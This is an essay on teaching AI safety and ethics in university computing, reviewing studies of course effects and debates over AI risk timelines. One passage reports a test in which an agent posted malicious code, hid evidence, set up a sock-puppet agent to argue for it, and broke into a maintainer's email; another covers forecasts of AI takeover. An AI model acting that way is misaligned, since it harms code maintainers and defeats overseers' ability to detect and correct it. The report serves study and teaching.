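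Safety is also becoming an ordinary degree subject in some places. In summer 2026, the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) offered master's students weekly lectures and exercises for six credits. Marking regular exercises could give such a course a record of how students' skill changed over the term, which Harvard's and Shibaura's courses lacked.

### What happens to the students afterwards

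Supporters of these courses often hope that some students will go on to work in AI safety. Neither Harvard's evaluation nor Shibaura's followed students after the course, so the only evidence is about students' plans.

Harvard asked students whether the course had affected their plans for study or work. The average answer was 3.63 out of 5, and 18 of the 32 who answered said "quite a bit" or "very much so". One student wrote that the course had strengthened an existing desire to work in AI safety. Another enjoyed it but did not intend to change research interests. The New Zealand organiser says that running the course probably had a major effect on several students' career plans, including the organiser's own.

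People who sign up for a safety course are more likely than most to end up in the field anyway. Chooi, Siwek and Wang wrote up Barak's first lecture, and one of them was a student already helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group. If that student takes a job in AI safety, the course may have had little influence on the decision.

Harvard could measure the difference, because it had more interest than places. Staff could admit the strongest 45 applicants as usual and draw lots among the next 40 for the last 20 places. Two years later, they could look up what those 40 were doing. Suppose 10 of the 20 admitted by lot and 4 of the 20 turned away were working on safety. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten, so staff would need to combine several years of results before they could be confident. The result would apply only to applicants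 near the cut-off.

### Leaving students hopeless

A course about how AI could go badly wrong may also discourage the people it is meant to recruit. *Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, by an instructor about to teach the subject for the fourth time in autumn 2024, describes this danger and several others. The instructor had mostly not seen these problems in class, so the warnings are based mainly on experience of planning such courses.

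The first warning is that students may conclude that disaster is certain because alignment is too hard and time is too short. To counter this, the instructor spends time on current research and policy work, including proposals to pause AI development, and shows students how they could contribute. For psychology or economics students, that means connecting the material to their subject and suggesting further courses, careers or activism.

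This is good teaching as long as the lecturer's hope is sincere. A lecturer who thinks the danger is very great should not play it down to cheer up the class. Some of Barak's students left more hopeful. One had learned to approach AI with "cautious optimism", while another now thought AI safety was the most important problem in the world. Both could be reasonable conclusions from the same lectures, so a teacher should probably care more about whether students can defend their views than about their mood.

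Other students may find the subject strange, especially if a course begins with machines that suddenly threaten humanity. The instructor recommends starting with the history of AI and how researchers arrived at today's language models. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes an autumn 2023 course that combined AI safety with philosophy and the study of how science and technology affect society, for students who might know nothing about AI. For keen engineers who see only progress, the instructor recommends using the industry's own vocabulary and plenty of examples.

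When students think AI ethics matters more than alignment, the instructor also advises teachers to show them that the harms they care about are misalignment that is already happening. This argument works for hiring software that favours people like the firm's past employees, but it works badly for a camera system that helps a government track its critics. The camera system may do exactly what its owners want, so a student can object to it without misunderstanding alignment.

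## Whether the teaching changes judgement and conduct

Students' career plans and confidence scores are self-reported. A few studies go further and test whether students notice ethical problems, how well they reason about them, or what they would decide in a hypothetical case. Hardly any studies record what students do after an ethics class, and the best of those examines their food purchases on campus.

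### Noticing a problem that nobody has pointed out

Engineers can't act on a problem they haven't noticed. Designers such as Aza Raskin, known for inventing the endlessly scrolling feed, often say they did not foresee the harm their products caused. Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework*, argue that most tests of ethics teaching don't measure this foresight. Some tests measure how well students reason about a dilemma once someone has described it. Others ask about ethics directly, which may prompt students to notice issues they would otherwise have missed.

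REGAIN covers six parts of a decision: Reasoning, Evaluation of one's own judgement, Goals, Awareness of moral issues, Information-seeking, and Norms (what students think developers usually do). Students imagine developing four products, such as facial recognition software. Only the last two descriptions mention ethical concerns. Direct questions about ethics come only after the second and fourth products, so students consider the first two without being prompted to think about ethics.

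The researchers, most of them at Princeton, tried this on an undergraduate technology ethics course in spring 2023. The course taught moral theories, cases of harm and research on why people in organisations fail to speak up, and had students act out decisions in a software team. At the end, 67 of its 132 students took the survey, along with 315 students at the same university who had not taken the course. These are the two groups' average answers on seven-point scales.

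| Question | Took the course | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Would rely on deliberation | 5.82 | 5.43 |
| Would rely on intuition | 3.54 | 4.05 |
| Long-term consequences are predictable | 3.49 | 4.10 |
| Would consider the organisation's goals | 4.74 | 5.13 |
| Would consider society's goals | 5.72 | 5.36 |
| The situation raises moral issues | 5.77 | 5.20 |
| Would look for more information | 6.13 | 5.72 |

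All the differences in the table are statistically significant. The groups did not differ in their confidence about making the decisions, so a survey of confidence alone would not have detected these differences. Students from the course also believed more strongly that developers put their own careers first. That belief might prepare them for working life or persuade them that objecting is pointless.

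Most of these measures are self-ratings in which students predicted how they would decide. The exception is an open question about which factors a developer should consider. Students who took the course more often used words such as "fairness" and "bias", whether or not the description had mentioned an ethical concern. This is better evidence than the self-ratings that they noticed ethical concerns, although the lectures could also have taught them the vocabulary.

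Foster-Hanson and colleagues had expected the gap in moral awareness to depend on whether the description named the harm, but it did not. They therefore don't claim that the course made students better at anticipating unlabelled harms. They also can't say that the course caused the differences. They had planned to survey everyone before and after, but only 33 students from the course completed both surveys, and students who choose an ethics course may already be more alert to ethics.

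### Confidence and reasoning can change separately

Recent studies of computing students have mostly measured attitudes. *Embedded Ethics in CS* (Farghally, Seyam and Ellis, 2025) describes ethics assignments that Virginia Tech added to three courses in spring 2024. Second-year students wrote a program that sorts songs into playlists, then argued about who owns music made with generative AI. Third-year students calculated the carbon footprint of inefficient algorithms and read about discrimination in organ-donation queues. Final-year students had to address the ethical problems of software they designed.

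Students rated six statements, mainly about their confidence and the importance of ethics, before and after the assignments. Ratings rose significantly on four statements among 444 second-year students and on four among 121 third-year students, but on only one among 38 final-year students. The final-year students had already taken a compulsory ethics course, which Farghally and colleagues think might explain the difference. But with just 38 students in that group, the survey could easily have missed a real improvement.

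The study had no comparison group, so something else that term may have raised the ratings. It also didn't use the third-year instructor's marks for four essays by each student, all marked against the same three criteria. These were better evidence than the ratings because comparing early and late essays could have shown whether students' arguments improved, although the topics differed.

A shorter intervention, of three lectures on AI ethics and regulation, changed less. *The AI Policy Module* (Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues, 2025) surveyed graduate students before and after the lectures and found significant changes in only 6 of 14 attitudes. Students became more worried about current AI and more confident about discussing its regulation, but not significantly more confident about applying ethical principles in their own work. They also agreed more that companies and governments should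 do more to protect people and that governments already regulate AI adequately, though these two opinions are somewhat at odds.

The biggest rise, from 3.11 to 3.67 on a five-point scale, was in following news about regulation. This item appears in the results table as "I tend to follow/will follow", so the first survey may have asked about a habit and the second about an intention. Weichert and colleagues collected 44 answers before the lectures and 30 after, and did not match them by student. If the least interested students skipped the second survey, the averages would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

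A graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder had the opposite result, with better reasoning and unchanged attitudes. Ethics was part of the technical homework. In one assignment, students used people's voices and physical signals in an interview to predict whether they were employable, then considered what would happen if a company used such a system. In a team project on detecting depression from speech, students tested for bias and tried to reduce it. Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari (2025), in *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, found no significant change in attitudes on a 28-item questionnaire. But in essays about dilemmas such as using AI to select employees, the average depth of students' discussion rose from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 3.

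The gain is small, only 33 students completed both surveys, and they had seen the essay questions before. Still, the essays show what students could do as well as how they felt, and the attitude questionnaire alone would have suggested that the course had no effect.

A three-year project funded by the US National Science Foundation compared students who had embedded modules in engineering ethics with students who took stand-alone courses and a control group. Both kinds of teaching raised students' scores for seeing other people's perspectives, moral courage and confidence in handling moral problems. Neither improved moral judgement or knowledge of the rules for responsible research, and the stand-alone courses did no better than the modules. Surveys of students' confidence, including those from Toronto and Northeastern, are therefore a poor substitute for a test of skill.

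A skill test can also mislead. *Real-World AI Ethics Preparation* (Bara, 2025) reports on 50 computer science students in Algeria who volunteered for six 90-minute debate workshops. Their average score on a test of ethical reasoning rose from 43.98 to 64.12, a gain of 2.28 standard deviations, nearly four times the standardised difference at Toronto. The gains also varied less than is usual for workshops. Their standard deviation was only 3.13 points, so if they followed a bell curve, about 95% of students improved by 14 to 26 points. Bara designed the test for the workshops, so the students may have learned which considerations earned marks, and there was no control group to check this.

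Better reasoning may not change a decision either. *Applied Ethics via Encouraging Intuitive Reflection and Deliberate Discourse* (Wiese and Magana, 2024) describes a class of 96 students at Purdue University who discussed the case of a developer whose property-investment software disadvantages poor areas. She must choose between releasing it now, because her struggling company needs the money, and spending longer reducing the bias. Students wrote down their gut reaction, then examined the facts and debated them. They mostly used reasoning to defend their first choice, and were not inclined to change it even when they learned something new. This is a failure only if the first choice was wrong. A student who wanted to fix the bias from the start had no need to switch, but may have learned to explain that choice.

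### Decisions in invented cases

Many computing courses teach the ACM code of ethics, which ACM intends as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and received a short version of the code and a link to the full text.

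The participants then decided what to do in 11 cases, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted online. Seeing the code made no significant difference in any case, for students or professionals. In one case, modelled on the Volkswagen scandal, participants chose whether to write software that cheats a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to write it, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. Among the students, the figures were 5 of 29 and 7 of 34.

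With about 50 professionals in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of around 27 percentage points or more on the cheating question, so it could not rule out a smaller but useful effect. Both groups had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared reading a code with reading a general reminder. Reading a code for a few minutes is also much less than taking a course. The result is still a good reason to doubt that a lecture and a quiz on the code would change many decisions.

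McNamara and colleagues found more encouraging evidence for case studies. Afterwards, 19 students mentioned that they recognised the Volkswagen story. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Knowing how the real case ended may have changed their decision. But students who follow such news may care more about ethics anyway, and those who recognised the case also knew which answer would look bad. Researchers could separate these explanations by having a random half of the students read about a different corporate scandal before they decide.

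Working engineers are a better group to ask about the lasting effects of a degree. *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, by Cech and Finelli, reports a 2022 survey of 120 American engineers. The survey asked what ethics training they remembered from university, and had them imagine discovering that their boss was falsifying data about a new phone camera. Depending on the version, the false data concerned toxic materials, the camera's performance on different skin tones, access for disabled people or sexual harassment in the team.

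Engineers who remembered ethics training were much less likely to call the problem irrelevant to their work. The difference was about a full point on a five-point scale for those who recalled training in ethical responsibilities (p below 0.001). The results on reporting the boss were weaker:

| Training that engineers remembered | Change in agreement that reporting is "outside my comfort zone" | p-value |
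|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities to public welfare | −0.47 | 0.059 |
| Consequences of engineering for society | −0.37 | 0.081 |
| Ethical responsibilities | −0.14 | 0.489 |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and only about 23 people remembered training in public welfare. The question was also about comfort, and some people report wrongdoing despite being very uncomfortable. The type of wrongdoing had a larger effect than any training. Engineers felt almost a point less comfortable reporting the harassment data than the toxicity data.

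Even a stronger association would not show that the training worked. The engineers had finished their highest degree nine years earlier on average, and someone who cares about public welfare is more likely to remember a lecture on it than someone who doesn't. Engineers who already cared may also have chosen optional ethics courses as students. Either of these could produce the same results even if the teaching had no effect.

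The rest of an engineering degree may weaken students' concern for public welfare. Foster-Hanson and colleagues cite Erin Cech's 2014 article *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, which found that this concern fell during students' degrees. If so, a module that kept concern steady for four years would have had an effect, but a before-and-after survey would not detect it. The decline may be too slow to matter within one term, since the scores of Toronto's comparison group hardly moved. Over a whole degree, researchers would need to follow students who did not take the module to know whether it had worked.

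### An experiment that checked students' receipts

Researchers outside computing have done only a little more to measure conduct. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of student donations to charity. Together, the four studies suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect, but they were too few to settle the question. In research on professors, those in philosophy were much more likely than the rest to say that eating meat is wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

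*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a controlled experiment conducted in 2017 with 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, some discussion groups in four philosophy courses studied the ethics of eating meat, while the others studied charitable giving. The meat groups read a ten-page article against eating meat, could watch an 11-minute video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, and Cokelet predicted that students would buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change.

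About a week later, 43% of the students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained records of the campus food purchases of 495 students who paid with their student cards. The table covers purchases of at least $4.99, which leaves out most small snacks and drinks.

| Topic of the class | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
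|---|---|---|
| Eating meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Charitable giving | 51.6% | 51.9% |

After one class, the share of purchases containing meat fell by about an eighth. Students did not know that anyone would examine their purchases, so they had no reason to try to impress their teachers. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the calculation counts purchases rather than students. Because one student's lunches tend to be alike, the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

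In another part of the experiment, students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant that advertised its vegan dishes. The teaching had no detectable effect on what they bought. Just under 10% of the voucher users in each group chose a vegetarian or vegan item. Only a third of students used their vouchers, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

It is also unclear what changed students' behaviour. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, some of whom told their students so. Students may have responded to the argument, the video or the example of a teacher they liked. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) describes a repeat of the approach with 730 students, only half of whom were shown the video. Students ate less meat after studying meat ethics.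 The paper also cites a separate 2020 study by Jalil and colleagues that found a fall in meat purchases.

### From the cafeteria to the office

These experiments refute the claim that ethics classes never change what people do. They are much weaker evidence about engineers, because buying lunch is an unusually easy way to act on a moral belief. A student makes the choice several times a week, alone and without asking anyone. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the topic partly for this reason, and also because students' opinions on it were unsettled and most philosophers who write about it lean the same way.

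A programmer often decides alone whether to store users' birth dates, or whether to check a model's errors separately for men and women. One Toronto student added accessibility features on a work placement without being asked. If ethics teaching changes conduct at work, the change will probably show first in small choices like these.

Refusing an employer is different because people can lose their salary and sometimes their career. McNamara and colleagues note that software engineers in the Volkswagen case objected to their managers about the cheating devices but did not go to the authorities. They had already noticed the problem, so a lesson in spotting ethical issues would have added little. Cech and Finelli likewise conclude that better education is probably not enough without safer and more reliable ways to report concerns.

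The effects of teaching may also fade with time. Food purchases were recorded within weeks of the class, but an engineer may not face a first serious conflict until years after graduating. At Toronto, even students' interest and confidence faded between terms.

### A trial that would settle the question

None of these studies combines random assignment with a record of professional conduct, as a trial would have to. Randomising students within a course is feasible. In *An Experimental Ethics Approach to Robot Ethics Education* (Williams, Zhu and Grollman, 2020), 19 students at the Colorado School of Mines helped run an experiment on how people speak to robots, while 13 classmates only attended a lecture about it. A quiz showed no clear benefit from taking part, but the class was very small, and the quiz tested what students remembered, not how they behaved.

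A larger trial could randomly assign sections of compulsory programming courses at several universities. Half the sections would get an ethics module in each of three courses, and the rest would spend the same hours on another professional skill, such as explaining technical work to clients. Every student would keep the ethics teaching that the degree already requires, because accredited departments can't drop it. The trial would therefore measure the effect of adding the modules to that teaching, but not the effect of having no ethics teaching at all.

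The main test would come a year later, in a course with no ethics content. For an ordinary assignment, students would build a model that ranks job applicants for a client. The data would include private medical notes, and background documents would show that the applicants had never agreed to share the notes. Researchers would record who used the notes, who removed them and who warned the instructor. Some students, chosen at random, would instead get data that applicants had agreed to share, to check whether the modules had simply taught students to report a problem whether or not there was one. Markers would not know who had taken the modules.

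Suppose 20% of students without the modules would warn the instructor, and universities would consider the modules worth their cost only if they raised this to 30%. If researchers could assign students individually, they would need about 590 for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But students in the same section share a teacher, who may affect their answers. In the meat experiment, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the teacher. To allow for this, researchers would multiply the required number by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of students in a section and r measures how alike they are. With sections of 25 and an r of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.2, so the trial would need about 1,300 students in 52 sections.

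How people act under an employer needs a separate test. Two years after the modules, the researchers could offer the same people a week of paid programming through an outside firm. The manager would offer a bonus for finishing the product by Friday, and the programmers would discover a serious flaw on Thursday. The researchers would give half of them, again chosen at random, the name of someone outside the project who handles concerns. If the modules made people more likely to report the flaw only when they had that name, employers would have to change as well as universities.

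If half the students could not be reached by then, the trial would need to start with about 1,850 students in 74 sections to detect the same overall difference. It would need considerably more students to find out whether the named contact made the modules more effective. An ethics board would also have to approve the trial, because the job would involve deceiving people. The meat researchers never told students that they had examined the students' purchases, because they judged that doing so would do more harm than good. Staying silent would be much harder to defend after a week of pressure from a fictional manager, so the researchers in this trial should tell everyone the truth at the end and pay them all the bonus.

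## The dispute over whether students need this now

Universities have to choose what to teach long before anyone could finish such a trial. Their choice depends partly on how soon advanced AI could become dangerous, and AI researchers disagree widely about that.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher then at the Chinese web company Baidu, thought the danger was too remote to work on. In an interview reprinted in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't try to stop AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't try to prevent overpopulation on Mars. People might face the problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it yet. He repeated the comparison in March 2016, according to Fortune (2016), and said he didn't object to others forming committees to study the question.

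Ng was explaining his own choice of work, but the argument applies at least as well to teaching. Lecturers need definite material for each class and can't spend years exploring a vague problem, as researchers can. A 2015 course on losing control of AI would have relied heavily on thought experiments and taken time from problems that were already harming people.

Whatever one thinks of the forecasts, people can now work on the problem productively. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example from a lecture Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. The UK AI Security Institute was testing an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. When the code's maintainers got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and set up a second agent to pose as a user and argue that the request was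 reasonable. It also broke into a maintainer's email. A class can study a case like this, work out what the agent's training rewarded and design a test that would have caught the behaviour earlier. Harvard's applicants did similar work when they reproduced emergent misalignment.

The claim that the danger is centuries away also looks much weaker. A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons measure ability and not danger, but these results are hard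 to reconcile with the danger being centuries away.

Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, told his Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that nobody, including a president, could stop them. He puts the risk of a takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The second number is higher because a system might have that power and never use it.

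### Researchers who reject the forecasts

Ng has not changed his mind. In September 2026 he described warnings of extinction as science fiction and part of a publicity campaign to influence regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also used the term "science fiction" in an interview (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Jordan doesn't mind people discussing superintelligence as a far-fetched idea, but thinks it does young people real harm when it dominates public debate. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that many key inventions are still missing.

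Other critics accept that progress is fast but dispute what follows from it. METR also reported in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that this is evidence about automating AI research. An AI system could excel at AI research and still lack the data to outperform experts in other fields.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's records of real work. For the same models, the length of task completed 80% of the time is 33 times as long in the extrapolations as in OpenAI's records, and 41 times as long as in Google's. A 33-fold gap is roughly five doublings, so if real work followed the same curve as the tests, it would lag by only about 18 months. But Naam finds that the task length in OpenAI's records grew much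 more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap will keep widening.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) warns sceptics against dismissing the forecasts, partly because many well-informed people take them seriously. A university can teach safety without deciding who is right about 2027. Someone who graduates at 22 may work for more than 40 years, so the subject is worth some teaching time even if the most alarming dates are wrong by decades.

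AI safety would be worth teaching even if superintelligence never arrived. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Electrical engineers learn how to prevent fires and shocks, so the comparison supports teaching AI safety in the broad sense. But it also gives teachers a reason to spend more time on unreliable outputs and less on machines that resist control.

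### Whether a degree is too slow

Short forecasts can also be used to argue against the teaching. A student who started in autumn 2026 will normally graduate in 2030, after the three years in Christiano's warning have ended. According to Patel, Christiano hopes that AI systems will themselves work out how to align superintelligence while AI research is accelerating, which would leave little for a new graduate to do. The professional societies are even slower, since ten years passed between their 2013 and 2023 curriculum guidelines.

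The table shows how much a time horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow over the periods in which universities work. It illustrates the difference in pace and is not a forecast.

| Period | Doublings | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One semester (about 3.6 months) | 1 | 2 times |
| One year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| A four-year degree | 13.3 | About 10,000 times |
| The ten years between guidelines | 33.3 | About 10 billion times |

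Starting from 27 hours, four years of this growth would give a task of about 280,000 hours, or 140 years of full-time work. METR could not test a model on a task that long, because no person has ever had time to finish one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. That is reassuring about the past trend, but small errors grow quickly when it is extended. Over four years, task length would multiply by about 4,500 if the doubling time were 10% longer and by about 29,000 if it were 10% shorter.

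Even if correct, forecasts that AI will transform or end ordinary working life before first-year students graduate are no more a reason to drop safety than to drop databases and operating systems, and nobody proposes to cancel those courses. If the forecasts are wrong, a university that dropped safety because of them would send out several years of graduates who had never studied it.

The argument does give a reason to change which students are taught first. Students due to graduate in 2027, 2028 and 2029 had already started their degrees when Christiano spoke. A department that took his warning seriously would begin with final-year and graduate students, whereas the 2023 guidelines recommend starting in the first year. A department could do both by giving older students a safety course while changing its introductory classes.

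Universities can also change their courses faster than their guidelines change. Harvard's philosophers can write a new module for the following semester, and Barak revised his course after one year. Lessons about particular chatbots go out of date quickly, but students can still learn from the off-switch game, which dates from 2016. The better plan is probably to keep the core ideas and replace the examples every year.

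### What is left to teach when AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so there may soon be fewer programmers to teach. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) cites payroll data covering millions of American workers. Since late 2022, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 16% relative to jobs less exposed to AI.

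The remaining programmers may also make fewer ethical choices. The previous evidence suggested that teaching would first affect small decisions, such as whether to store users' birth dates. If a coding agent makes a thousand such decisions in an afternoon, the agent's values matter more than those of the person who started it. On this view, a university would do more good by training a few specialists to align coding agents than by giving every student an ethics module.

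The white paper takes the opposite view. It reports on two workshops that the National University of Singapore held with Google, one with 30 teachers and practitioners in November 2025 and one with 60 students and recent graduates in January 2026. Participants compared AI to a junior engineer who produces working code quickly but often makes poor decisions about security or the structure of a system. People would therefore spend more time deciding what to build, for whom and why, and checking whether the result is right. The teachers also wanted graduates to take legal and moral responsibility for systems, including deciding whether AI is the right approach.

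Each person's judgement matters more on a smaller team. Suppose that ten programmers work on hiring software, and each has a 20% chance of objecting if it uses applicants' private medical notes. If they act independently, the chance that at least one objects is 89%. If one programmer does the same work with AI agents, the chance is 20%. Real colleagues influence each other, so the first figure is probably too high, but a firm that replaces nine of its ten programmers still loses most of the people who might have objected.

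The white paper is less convincing when it presents checking as a lasting human advantage. It suggests telling students that machines can generate code but cannot yet prove it correct. However, AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check. Such a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and a program can do that and still do the wrong thing, as Russell's vacuum cleaner did.

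METR's newer tests give some support to the idea that people are still needed for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A curriculum shouldn't depend on these weaknesses lasting, because the next models may not have them. Responsibility is a firmer reason to teach judgement. Even if an AI system specified and checked software better than any graduate, somebody would still have to decide whether to rely on it and answer to anyone it harmed.

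Students may find it harder to develop that judgement if AI does their exercises. The white paper cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students in which free use of GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48%, but exam scores fell by 17% once the students had to work without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. In another trial it cites, experienced programmers took 19% longer with earlier AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster, so a survey of their confidence would not have detected the slowdown. Current tools are much better, so the slowdown may be gone, but the trial shows how wrong people can be about their own work with AI.

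The workshop participants made proposals but did not test them. They chose to attend, about half of the students came from institutions in Singapore, and Google sells one of the coding tools they discussed. The case for teaching specification and responsibility is good, but nobody at the workshops showed that such teaching produces graduates who do either well.

### The crowded timetable

New material has to fit into a degree that is already full. A compulsory 45-hour course on ethics and safety would take as much class time as a sixth of the core in the 2023 guidelines. Georgia Tech surveyed the heads of graduate studies at 81 American computing programmes. Of these, 72% thought master's degrees should require ethics, but only 46% said that theirs required an ethics course. One reason for hesitation about requiring ethics was that it would displace a technical course.

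Some students also question the time spent on ethics. Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy*, interviewed 13 students at a large American public university whose computing majors must take an ethics course. Two doubted that ethics was an effective use of time in technical classes. A third, who faced another ethics course in graduate school, thought two courses were "a little too much ethics" and would rather study the subject on their own.

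The workshop participants in Singapore proposed "breadcrumbs", small exercises or questions spread across many courses. A ten-minute exercise in each of 20 courses would take just over three hours. A database teacher could ask who might be harmed if a table leaked, and a machine learning teacher could later return to the same people when a model uses their data. Breadcrumbs resemble Harvard's modules, but they would be much smaller and taught by each course's usual teacher.

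Such small pieces may be too thin to teach much, since even Harvard's longer sessions left some students dissatisfied. The same white paper advises teachers to avoid shallow coverage of many new topics in the early years. It also names lack of time as a central obstacle, especially if teachers have to mark how students reason as well as what they produce. Marking 300 written answers after a ten-minute discussion, for example, could take days.

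AI makes this teaching more necessary, but it may also free some of the time for it. If students spend fewer hours memorising syntax, a department can use some of those hours to teach them to specify a system and judge its effects. The objection that the curriculum is already crowded is a good reason not to add a large compulsory course without the staff to teach it, but a poor reason not to replace one example in an existing optimisation lecture with a badly chosen objective.

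### Programmers and the people who employ them

Even if a department has time to teach ethics, its students may be the wrong people to teach, because programmers don't usually choose a company's business model, set its deadlines or decide which customers it accepts. Moshe Vardi argued in his 2019 essay on ethics in computing that the remedy for a harmful business model is laws and regulation. Ethics courses can even help companies avoid such rules, because they make harm seem to come from badly educated employees.

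Weichert and colleagues interviewed a student they call Spencer, who did not want regulation of AI technology itself and said that "what I believe we need is regulation of AI organizations". The Volkswagen case also suggests that organizations need regulation, because the engineers' objections did not stop the cheating.

This is a strong argument against expecting a course to fix an industry, but a weaker one against teaching the course, because rules for companies depend on people who can apply them. The white paper compares computing with civil engineering, where a qualified person is accountable for a design. Computing has no widely accepted equivalent, even for code in safety-critical systems. If a law required someone to sign off on the hiring software, that would protect applicants only if the person signing knew how to test for bias and what to do when a test failed.

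Good teaching can also cover institutions, including how a regulator investigates a company, what protection a whistleblower has and when a professional body can help. Many students apparently don't learn this. In a survey of 117 students, Weichert and colleagues found that only 46% thought their courses prepared them to discuss AI policy and regulation, and fewer than half said their AI or machine learning courses had covered government regulation of AI. A related Virginia Tech thesis, *AI Education for the AI Generation* (2025), describes computing students as distrustful of policymaking institutions and disengaged from them. A course that discussed only personal choices would not change that, and could leave graduates blaming themselves for decisions their managers made.

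### Politics in the classroom

Some computing teachers resist teaching ethics partly because it involves political subjects such as regulation, inequality and the conduct of large companies. Georgia Tech recorded this objection but does not report how many teachers held it or what they had seen. Their worry has some basis. Northeastern's researchers counted it as progress when more students agreed that all technology design is value laden, a claim that philosophers dispute. The 2023 guidelines also give core hours to diversity, equity and inclusion, a subject that divides Americans along party lines. Students who disagree on such points may reasonably suspect that they have to hide their views to get a good mark.

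AI safety courses can have the same fault. Jordan thinks many young people at AI companies live among others who treat science-fiction scenarios as ordinary conversation. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. A lecturer who taught Christiano's forecast as settled fact, without assigning Jordan or Naam, would give students one side of an ongoing dispute.

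Leaving the subject out would not make a degree neutral, because students who spend a term maximising an objective without ever asking who chose it also learn something about whose interests count. Teachers can reduce the risk of indoctrination by marking students' reasoning rather than their conclusions. In the hiring case, an examiner could give full marks both to a student who argues that the firm should use the software and to one who argues that it should not, provided each identifies the people affected and answers the best objection. Princeton's debates go further by including assigned critics.

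Another student interviewed by Weichert and colleagues was discouraged because AI ethics always raised questions with no definitive answer. This is some evidence that the course was not teaching a political line. A teacher could help this student by separating questions that have answers, such as whether the software rejects more women than men with the same qualifications, from open ones, such as how much accuracy a firm should give up to change that.

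### Present harms and catastrophic risk

People who agree that students should learn about harm still disagree about which harms deserve the time. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes asking the technology critic Paris Marx why activists against human extinction have so little to do with data centre protesters. The audience laughed at the question. Marx has written that apocalyptic stories advertise how powerful AI companies' products are and draw attention away from more ordinary harms.

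For a teacher, the best argument for starting with present harms is that students can investigate them. A class studying hiring software can interview applicants, test the software's decisions, and find out within a term whether a fix worked. Nobody can check a plan for controlling superintelligence that way, so a weak plan may earn the same mark as a good one.

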